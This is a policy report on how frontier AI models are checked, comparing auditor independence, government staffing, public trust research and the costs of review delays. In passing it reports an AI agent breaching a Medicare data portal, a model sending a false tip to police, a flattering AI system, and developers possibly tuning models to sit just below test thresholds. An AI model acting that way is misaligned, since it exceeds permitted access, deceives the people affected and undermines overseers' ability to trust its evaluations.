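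Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having a manufacturer's own employees check its product. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees approve much of the plane's design on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did this approval work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

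In this case, the checkers were not separate enough from the maker, and the officials who were supposed to supervise were not properly informed. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and forbids companies from interfering with those employees' work.

AI companies face a similar problem when they check themselves. The European Union's Code of Practice requires a developer to make someone responsible for assessing how it manages severe risks and to report the results to its board or a similar body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditors could do this job. Such auditors report to the board instead of the managers they examine, and can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. The company still employs them, though, and Gomez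 and colleagues accept that outsourcing the work would raise fewer doubts about independence but would expose more sensitive information. They favour a mixed team in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. Under European rules, PIP had chosen and paid a private certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its production system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

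Even an honest certifier could have made this mistake, because there was no surprise visit and no test of the product itself. European rules adopted in 2017 require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI auditor who examines only records that the company has prepared could be fooled in the same way. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage, because a company would find it harder to mislead people who are there every week.

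### Staff and money in government

Public inspectors do not need repeat business from the companies they check, but they need money and skilled people. A developer that barely reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $9 million a day. CAISI's $10 million for all of fiscal 2026 would cover little more than a day of that spending.

A House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the federal AI security centre, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire.

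Other governments have done better. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The European AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them could supervise frontier models because the office also had to support research and encourage companies to use AI.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. It takes the number of officials who oversee other risky industries and scales it to the size of the American AI industry, which it puts at $25 billion. Staffing on the scale of aviation would mean 600 to 900 people, and on the scale of medical devices, 100 to 200. The paper calls these figures rough, since the need for audits does not always grow with an industry's revenue. The centre would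 struggle to reach even the lowest figure on $10 million. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including benefits and office space, it could afford 50 people, with nothing left for computing.

Governments pay less than leading AI developers, which makes it harder to hire evaluators. The standard US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Leading developers have offered researchers more than $300,000, plus shares. Some people will accept less to do public service or to get access to secret intelligence, and AISI has still built a large technical team. But a government that pays much less than industry should expect many of its best evaluators to leave after a few years, often for the companies they used to test.

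### Capture and political pressure

An overseer is captured when it favors the interests of the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery. An official may hope for a job at a developer, or may have worked there and still see problems the way former colleagues do. An agency may also avoid offending companies whose cooperation it needs. AISI faces all these pressures. It has published findings that developers would not have welcomed, but outsiders cannot know what it has left out.

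CAISI's recent troubles have more to do with politicians. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The administration has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

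In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but the lack of published reports is the bigger problem, because without them nobody outside government can tell whether politics has affected the findings.

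Executive Order 14409 concentrates power in a different agency, the NSA, whose director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. Officials may not notice flaws in a test they designed themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with the government's safety reviews of drugs and vehicles, which rely on some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

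The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which universities, non-profit bodies and companies run for the government. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

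This would give the NSA a competent second opinion from assessors with little reason to favour a developer, though they would have more reason to favour the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pick the assessors, and the NSA itself sponsors one of the four centres that the Federation names. The assessors would find it easier to disagree with the NSA if they also reported to Congress.

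### Dividing the work

Governments can share the work of checking with private firms. Stein and colleagues studied how nine existing systems divide this work, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. They split each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Aviation officials are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors.

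Officials generally do more of the checking when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risk is poorly understood, the work is expensive, or the information is sensitive. Private auditors do more when there are many products to check and the methods are well established.

The paper applies this pattern to AI. It recommends that government staff or government-appointed experts run the tests for critical dangers that require deep access to a model or involve secret information. For example, they might try to get help with a biological weapon from a model without safeguards. Private firms could run standard benchmarks and examine a company's management and most of its security, while officials would license these firms and punish poor work. The FRONTIER Act gives private assessors a larger role, and ARI's blueprint gives them a smaller one, at least at first.

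AI's resemblance to the other industries is debatable. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on features such as possible harm to outsiders and the sensitivity of the information. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on assumptions about how dangerous it is and how many companies will build it. Someone who expects catastrophes will therefore want officials to do much more of the checking than someone who does not.

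The study also describes who checks the work in each industry without measuring how well they do it. Officials play a large part in aviation and a small one in accounting, and both systems failed badly. The 737 MAX shows the risk of judging a system by its formal structure, because the FAA had the authority to examine MCAS closely but left much of that work to Boeing.

### How the current designs compare

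The table compares the main designs for checking AI with the system tested in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act entries follow its July text.

| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the report first | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A lottery | A central fund | The factory and the regulator | Independent engineers, who repeat 20% of readings |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Depends on a private agreement | The developer, which can redact parts | No public body |
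| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | The developer | The developer | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time | The Under Secretary |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | The developer | The AI Office, which can run its own evaluation |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president, who named the NSA | Taxpayers | The NSA | Nobody outside government |
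| Government examiners | The regulator | Taxpayers or industry fees | The regulator | Congress and the courts |

Among the private arrangements, the IVO best protects against a company hiding bad results, because officials receive the report when the company does. Its weakness is that the company picks the assessor. Congress could change this and still use private assessors by having the Under Secretary draw a name from the qualified IVOs and the developer pay a set fee into a central fund. A developer might reasonably object to an assessor that had recently worked for a competitor, so the law could let it reject a name for a stated conflict of interest. ARI's plan would partly remove the company's choice, because the government would eventually assign one of each developer's two private verifiers.

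Rechecking may be the most useful part of Gujarat's system to copy, especially for an agency with few staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that examining a model for a single danger can take up to a dozen people. If five developers each needed a team of 12 for each of four dangers, the government would need 240 people to do all the examinations at once, but only 48 to repeat a random fifth of them. The Under Secretary could already order a second assessment under the FRONTIER Act, but an IVO would have more reason to be careful if it knew that repeats were routine and could not predict which assessments would be repeated.

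Rechecking would not settle disputes over whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a good reason to leave that judgement to a public body that voters can hold responsible, even if private firms collect most of the evidence.

### A trial for AI auditors

Governments could find out which auditors check best by running their own version of the Gujarat trial. Each participating developer would list claims that an outsider can verify, for example that it ran a particular test before release or that a filter blocks certain requests. Auditors chosen by the company would check a random half of the claims, and auditors assigned by lottery would check the rest. A separate team would then recheck a sample without telling the auditors which claims it had picked.

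A small trial could detect a large difference between company-chosen and assigned auditors. If company-chosen auditors wrongly passed 29% of claims, as in Gujarat, and assigned auditors wrongly passed 6%, about 40 rechecked claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In practice, the trial would need more claims, because claims from the same company are likely to be true or false for the same reasons. Companies might also behave better than usual while they knew researchers were watching.

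Researchers could measure the checkers' skill by planting faults with a company's permission. They might add a record of a test that nobody ran, or weaken a filter on a private copy of a model. Teams from government, an IVO and the company's internal audit would get the same access and the same amount of time to find the faults.

If assigned auditors proved much more accurate than those developers chose, Congress should take the choice away from developers. If both did well, the FRONTIER Act's approach would look sound. If government teams found the most faults, the case for federal examiners would be stronger. If they found the fewest, Congress would have to pay for better staff or rely more on private firms. A trial of this kind could not show whether an agency will stand up to politicians. To judge that, the public would need several years of published findings, including some that embarrassed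 companies the government wanted to help.

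## Whether checking earns public trust

Politicians and companies often argue that checking AI will lead people to trust it and therefore use it more. People who trust AI do tend to use it more, but there is much less evidence that checking it makes people trust it.

### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. A federal body that checked AI companies would therefore start with less public confidence than the companies themselves. Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

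Trust in businesses' use of AI is also low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Overall trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, but the fall ended two years of gradual improvement.

Most Americans still want the government to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens, including 53% of Republicans, thought it had done too little to regulate AI. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. Poll respondents give up nothing by supporting a safety review, so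 these figures may overstate support for a real scheme that delayed a product people wanted.

People can distrust a government and still want it to regulate AI, perhaps because they think the current rules are weak. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI. They also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Putting government in charge instead of companies made only about a quarter as much difference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the companies.

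Americans may trust private checkers more than government ones. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI and 35% trusted the federal government. But Fathom campaigns for private verification, and the term "independent experts" may overstate trust in private auditors, because people would describe most auditors less favorably once they knew who paid them.

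### Does regulation go with trust?

The best evidence that regulation builds trust comes from a much larger survey. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought the existing rules and safeguards were adequate. People who thought the safeguards were adequate trusted AI much more. The correlation was 0.67, so differences in one attitude account for about 45% of the variation in the other.

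The correlation does not show that better rules would raise trust. One of the four statements used to measure the adequacy of regulation was that there were enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with AI. Someone who already trusted AI would probably agree with that, whatever the law required. Also, 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so knowledge of the rules cannot explain most respondents' trust.

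A major AI law can pass almost unnoticed. The EU's AI Act became law a few months before the survey, yet only 5% of Czechs knew of any AI rules. A third or fewer of respondents in Germany, France, Ireland, Sweden and Finland thought the safeguards were adequate, as in the United States and Australia. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so these results do not show that it failed to build trust.

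Attitudes to AI regulation vary widely between countries. About half of Indians thought AI needed regulation, compared with 86% of Finns. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A government seal of approval might therefore reassure people in Singapore but have little effect in the United States.

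The Melbourne researchers also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last of eight options, though 74% chose it. The right to keep one's data out of the system came first, with 86%. Many people may care more about keeping some control than about an auditor's approval.

People have continued to adopt AI without trusting it much. In Pew's survey, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, while 40% expected AI to harm society. Trust may matter more when the stakes are higher, since a person who doubts a chatbot can still ask it for a recipe but might not let it manage a pension.

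### Experiments with labels and certificates

Experiments can separate cause from correlation. Researchers show people the same AI system, randomly choose who sees it with a certificate, and compare the two groups' reactions.

In some of these experiments, certificates raised trust. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some pictures carried a traffic-light label that rated how well the product met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants trusted better-rated products more, were keener to use them and would pay more for them. They judged unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow light.

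Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, so they carried no information about the products, but people believed them anyway. An unearned green light would presumably have worked just as well, at least until customers tried the product.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, also found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI among 302 people, especially when the stakes were high. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, got similar results in three experiments, but also found that people trusted uncertified systems less after seeing a certified one. If certification were voluntary and expensive, a small company with a safe product could lose customers because it had not paid for a label.

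Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in an online experiment to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much to let an adviser invest. Each person got one of four advisers: a human, an AI with no quality assurance, an AI certified by TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), or an AI with a mathematical proof that it behaved correctly.

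| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance, but the study could have missed a modest effect on investment. The gap of about €4,300 between the verified and unassured advisers is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, and detecting a gap that small would take about 800 people in each group instead of 130. The certified adviser's description also stated that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, and a certificate with that caveat may be less persuasive than a green light.

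*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. In its experiment, seals generally had no effect on trust in the AI, but people who trusted the institution that issued the seal trusted the AI more. If the same applies to governments, a federal certificate would have the least effect on Americans who lack confidence in federal regulation.

General assurances do not seem to help much either. For *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used one of those two words. Calling the AI "trustworthy" made people see it as more benevolent and easier to use, but did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen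 and colleagues in which information about ethical AI barely changed citizens' trust in government projects. Their existing trust in government and worries about privacy mattered more.

Warnings have also had limited effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 participants used an AI system that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery reduced trust in the system's morals by up to 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen warned person would trust the system's morals less than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 55% of the time. The warnings did little to reduce the system's influence on people's views.

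Using an AI system can quickly affect people's trust in it more than a certificate does. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised trust in an AI system from 3.19 to 3.53 before anyone used it. Certification also made people slightly less vigilant. After people used the system, its reliability mattered most, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed them more than an uncertified one. A government that certified a model shortly before the model failed seriously might end up less trusted than one that had certified nothing.

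### Trusting the right systems

In these studies, researchers mostly measured whether trust went up or down, which O'Neill thinks is the wrong test. In a 2013 talk she argued that people should aim to trust the people and institutions that deserve it and distrust the rest, rather than to trust more in general. Doing so requires evidence of competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. For example, someone might sensibly trust a chatbot to translate a menu but not to set the dose of a medicine.

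By that test, Pfeuffer's random labels did harm, since they changed people's trust without giving them any true information. In the most encouraging experiment, overall use of AI hardly changed. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave people 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. People could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

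Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was imperfect because every good system scored well but so did a third of the bad ones. With four good systems and six bad ones, a person who picked at random would get the right answer 45% of the time, which is worse than deciding alone:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

Six of the ten systems had high scores, and four of those six were good. Picking at random from the high scorers would give the right answer 65% of the time:

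(4/6) × 90% + (2/6) × 15% = 65%

An imperfect score was therefore enough to make using AI worthwhile. Participants who saw the score avoided most of the bad systems and made better decisions, but they didn't delegate decisions to AI any more often. The benefits shrank when nine of the ten systems were bad. Another group got full information and could identify the one good system, but trusted it with only about 58% of decisions, fewer than they should have.

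O'Neill also argued in her 2002 Reith lectures that publishing information removes secrecy without necessarily preventing deception. People who know that outsiders will read their documents may write evasively, and the public may get more material than it can sort or assess. A developer could publish a 300-page safety report that leaves most readers no better able to judge its model. A score from a competent tester might help them more, as long as someone with the time and skill could examine the evidence behind it.

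O'Neill, for example, trusts a shop that lets her return socks without asking why, because it has given her the power to make it pay for a mistake. Anthropic similarly gave METR the power to embarrass it by giving up any veto over METR's reports. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which would remove one reason to believe what they say.

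### Embryo research in Britain

Supporters of oversight can point to Britain's experience with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and research on human embryos.

In 1984 the committee recommended that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public body. Keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for longer would be a crime. Some members wanted no embryo research at all.

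Many politicians agreed with the dissenters. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to stop embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the 14-day limit, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work the next year. By law, doctors and embryo researchers can't chair the Authority or hold most of its seats. Parliament later accepted more controversial techniques, including one in 2015 that creates embryos with DNA from three people.

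This history suggests, but does not prove, that a firm limit and a regulator that scientists do not control can help a disputed technology win acceptance. Scientists and patients campaigned hard between the two votes, and by 1990 IVF had given many couples children, which may also have changed opinions. The votes also measured only politicians' opinions, and politicians may have been more or less accepting of the technology than the public.

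Governments could easily put outsiders in charge of an AI regulator too, but an equivalent of the 14-day limit would be much harder to set, because nobody can measure a model's danger as precisely as an inspector can count days. The British authority could also control research by licensing the country's laboratories, whereas most AI models used in Britain are built abroad.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

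Europe also checked genetically modified (GM) crops, but many Europeans still rejected them. A 1990 law required companies to get official approval, based on a risk assessment, before selling such crops in the European Community.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Officials had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. Later that year, genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States began to arrive in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. Shoppers had been more receptive to a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that British supermarkets introduced in February 1996. It cost less than the alternatives and at first sold well.

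Opposition grew, and from 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops for about six years. It created a food safety authority and tightened the rules, including those on labelling. Many retailers removed GM ingredients from their products rather than label them. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops on grounds other than safety, and most did.

Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran focus groups in five European countries around 2000 to find out why people opposed genetically modified crops. Participants asked who needed the crops, who would profit and why nobody had consulted them, and another risk assessment would not have answered those questions. They also doubted that officials would admit to uncertainty, citing the handling of BSE.

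The case shows that careful checking may earn little trust if people distrust the checkers and see no benefit for themselves. People are less likely to reject AI as broadly, because many already find it useful. The mixed soya more closely resembles AI that employers, banks and public agencies use on people who never chose it. Europe also kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and meat from those animals needed no GM label, which shows that a technology can spread widely without public trust if people do not see it.

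### Secret tests and late warnings

The American government has given the public little evidence for judging how it checks AI models. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. CBS News reported that the government's voluntary framework for testing models was still unpublished in September. The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July was of limited use to Americans who wanted to know what their government had found in the American models they use.

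Testers have good security reasons to keep some things secret. If they publish their questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, making the scores much less informative. A developer that knows the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it. A detailed report could also help attackers, and some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

These reasons justify hiding particular tasks and methods of attack, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the subjects covered, the models tested or the broad results. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on a test network without giving instructions that a criminal could follow. Whether to publish thresholds is harder to decide, because developers could exploit them but outsiders need them to judge whether officials apply the same rule to every company.

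Companies have been slow to disclose some incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

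Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, so that attackers cannot use it first. That can justify a delay in telling the public, but not the victim, who may need to close the hole and check what was taken. A reporting deadline would also need a duty to monitor, because a company can't report what it has not noticed. Both cases probably fall outside California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

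Several compromises would protect secrets and still give people something to judge:

- Testers could publish their general methods and results while keeping the test questions private, and release old questions once they have replaced them.
- Companies could tell the affected organisation and the government at once, then tell the public after a fix or by a fixed date, whichever came first.
- Members of Congress with security clearance, or assessors from the federally funded research centres, could read the full reports and say publicly whether the summaries were fair.
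- Regulators could publish totals of incidents without naming companies, as New York plans to do, though totals would not help people choose between products.

Letting companies choose whether to publish their results would work badly. People in Pfeuffer's experiment treated an unlabelled product as an average one, so a company with a poor result would gain by hiding it. The side effect that de Almeida and colleagues found might reduce this advantage, but only if buyers regularly saw labels on competing products. A rule that required every developer to publish the same short set of results would remove the option of hiding a poor one.

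### An experiment on real use

No experiment described here tested whether government checks of frontier models change how people use those models over months. Researchers could run such an experiment with two real AI assistants that differ in accuracy on, for example, tax questions. Volunteers would use them for three months and earn money for correct answers.

The researchers would divide the volunteers at random into five groups. One group would get no information about the assistants. Two groups would see a seal on both assistants, from a government agency in one group and from a private auditor in the other. The last two groups would see each assistant's test results, one as a short score and the other as a full report. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in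 total.

Halfway through, the weaker assistant would develop a harmless fault. Half of each group would hear about it the same day, and the rest a month later. The researchers would then compare how much each half trusted the assistant, its developer and whoever had checked it.

The most important measure would be how much more often people relied on the better assistant than on the worse one. If scores widened that gap, governments would have good reason to publish them. If a seal raised reliance on both assistants equally, it would encourage misplaced trust. If neither changed people's behaviour, politicians should stop promising that oversight will speed adoption and defend it on safety grounds alone.

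The experiment could not show how people would judge protection against catastrophes, because they can't observe that protection while doing their taxes. Repeated surveys in Illinois and neighbouring states, before and after the Illinois audits begin, would help show this. The surveys should include a question about whether people have heard of the audits, because a law can't directly change the trust of people who don't know about it.

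## What checking costs in delayed or lost benefits

Every check on an AI model takes staff time, and some delay the model's release. A delay can keep a doctor from using the model to spot an illness, or a bank from using it to repair its software. Checks may burden small companies more than large ones, because a safety report takes about as much work for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million.

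Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. They can expect angry headlines and a hearing in Congress if they approve a product that kills people, but few complaints if they delay one that would have saved just as many lives, because nobody can tell who would have lived. Medicine has the longest record on whether such caution does more harm than good.

### Medicines after 1962

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the 180-day deadline for FDA decisions and let the agency stop or change clinical trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the average number of drugs with new chemical formulas introduced each year fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing out on good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones,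 and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

The number of new drugs had already fallen before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman used a statistical model to predict that it would have recovered to about 41 a year without the law. His conclusion depends heavily on that prediction, which he based on only 15 years of data. But a comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

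Critics called the delay a "drug lag". Economists later compared American companies with British ones and found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but fell more in America. The law therefore probably caused part of the decline, though Peltzman had blamed it for all of it.

His estimate left out drug safety. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and the FDA had kept it off the American market under the older law. That case supports safety reviews but not the new requirement to prove that drugs work. A review of drugs already on sale provides better evidence for that requirement. The FDA and outside experts examined 3,443 products from before 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. People who took one of these may have missed a treatment that worked.

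Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and, in return, set deadlines for its reviews. Over the next eight years the agency increased its reviewers by 77%, and the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months to 14. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Governments that want quick AI reviews have a similar reason to pay for more evaluators.

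*Peltzman Revisited* returns to the question with newer data and finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". It also identifies a harm that earlier studies missed. People waiting for an approved drug may turn to unsafe treatments outside the FDA's control. Similarly, AI users could download an unchecked open-weight model while a safer one is under review.

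Delay matters more for AI than for drugs in one respect. Doctors may prescribe a good drug for decades, so a year-long review takes up only a small part of its useful life. Developers replace frontier models within months, so a model could be replaced before a review that long is finished.

### What companies pay

The best-known estimates for AI concern the EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 system, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, they would add at most about 8.5%.

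A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up. In a study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000. At the top of that range, the cost per product would be €330,000 for a start-up with one product and €6,600 for a company with 50. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Some of the researchers objected that he had treated their worst case as typical.

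Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows how a broad rule can help incumbents. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that the market for website technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, became 17% more concentrated shortly after enforcement began, and that Google gained relative to its rivals.

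The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the American frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. Suppose a state law requires a developer to employ 25 more people at $400,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the point at which the fullest state duties begin, and 0.05% for a company with $20 billion. The smaller company is at a disadvantage, but the expense is unlikely to drive it out of business. Licensing could cost it much more, because it might have to pay its researchers for months before it was allowed to sell anything.

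### Late arrivals in Europe

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed competition law.

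These delays all ended before the EU's rules for frontier models took effect in August 2025, so safety testing did not cause them. But they show that uncertainty about a law can hold up a product for months, even without a formal review.

Testing can be quick. AISI's hardest hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, and OpenAI had released the model by 17 November. The months spent building the test need not delay a release, because evaluators can do that work before a model exists. Tests of biological risk that need hundreds of volunteers take much longer. A government that required such a test before every release would delay the benefits of new models far longer than one that accepted a few days of automated tests.

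### Thirty days of progress

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 30-day wait costs a little over one point:

14 × 30/365 = 1.15 points

Trump's executive order allows an access period of up to 30 days. According to BGR, a lobbying firm, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which would mean a loss of about 3.5 points, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, which would mean a loss of about half a point.

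Progress may have sped up since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. Epoch's trend predicted about 168 for that date. The record in June was 162.5, so the best score rose over those five months at a rate of about 27 points a year. At that rate, a 30-day delay would mean losing 2.3 points of progress. This probably overstates the pace, because the period ends with an unusually strong model and Epoch changed its scoring method partway through. From September 2024 to November 2026, the average was about 17 points a year, or 1.4 points for 30 days.

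Whether a point or two matters to a company depends on how close its rivals are.

| Models compared | Gap in points | Time to gain that much at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, August 2026 | 0.8 | 20 days |
| Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, August 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 9 November 2026 | 5 | 4.3 months |

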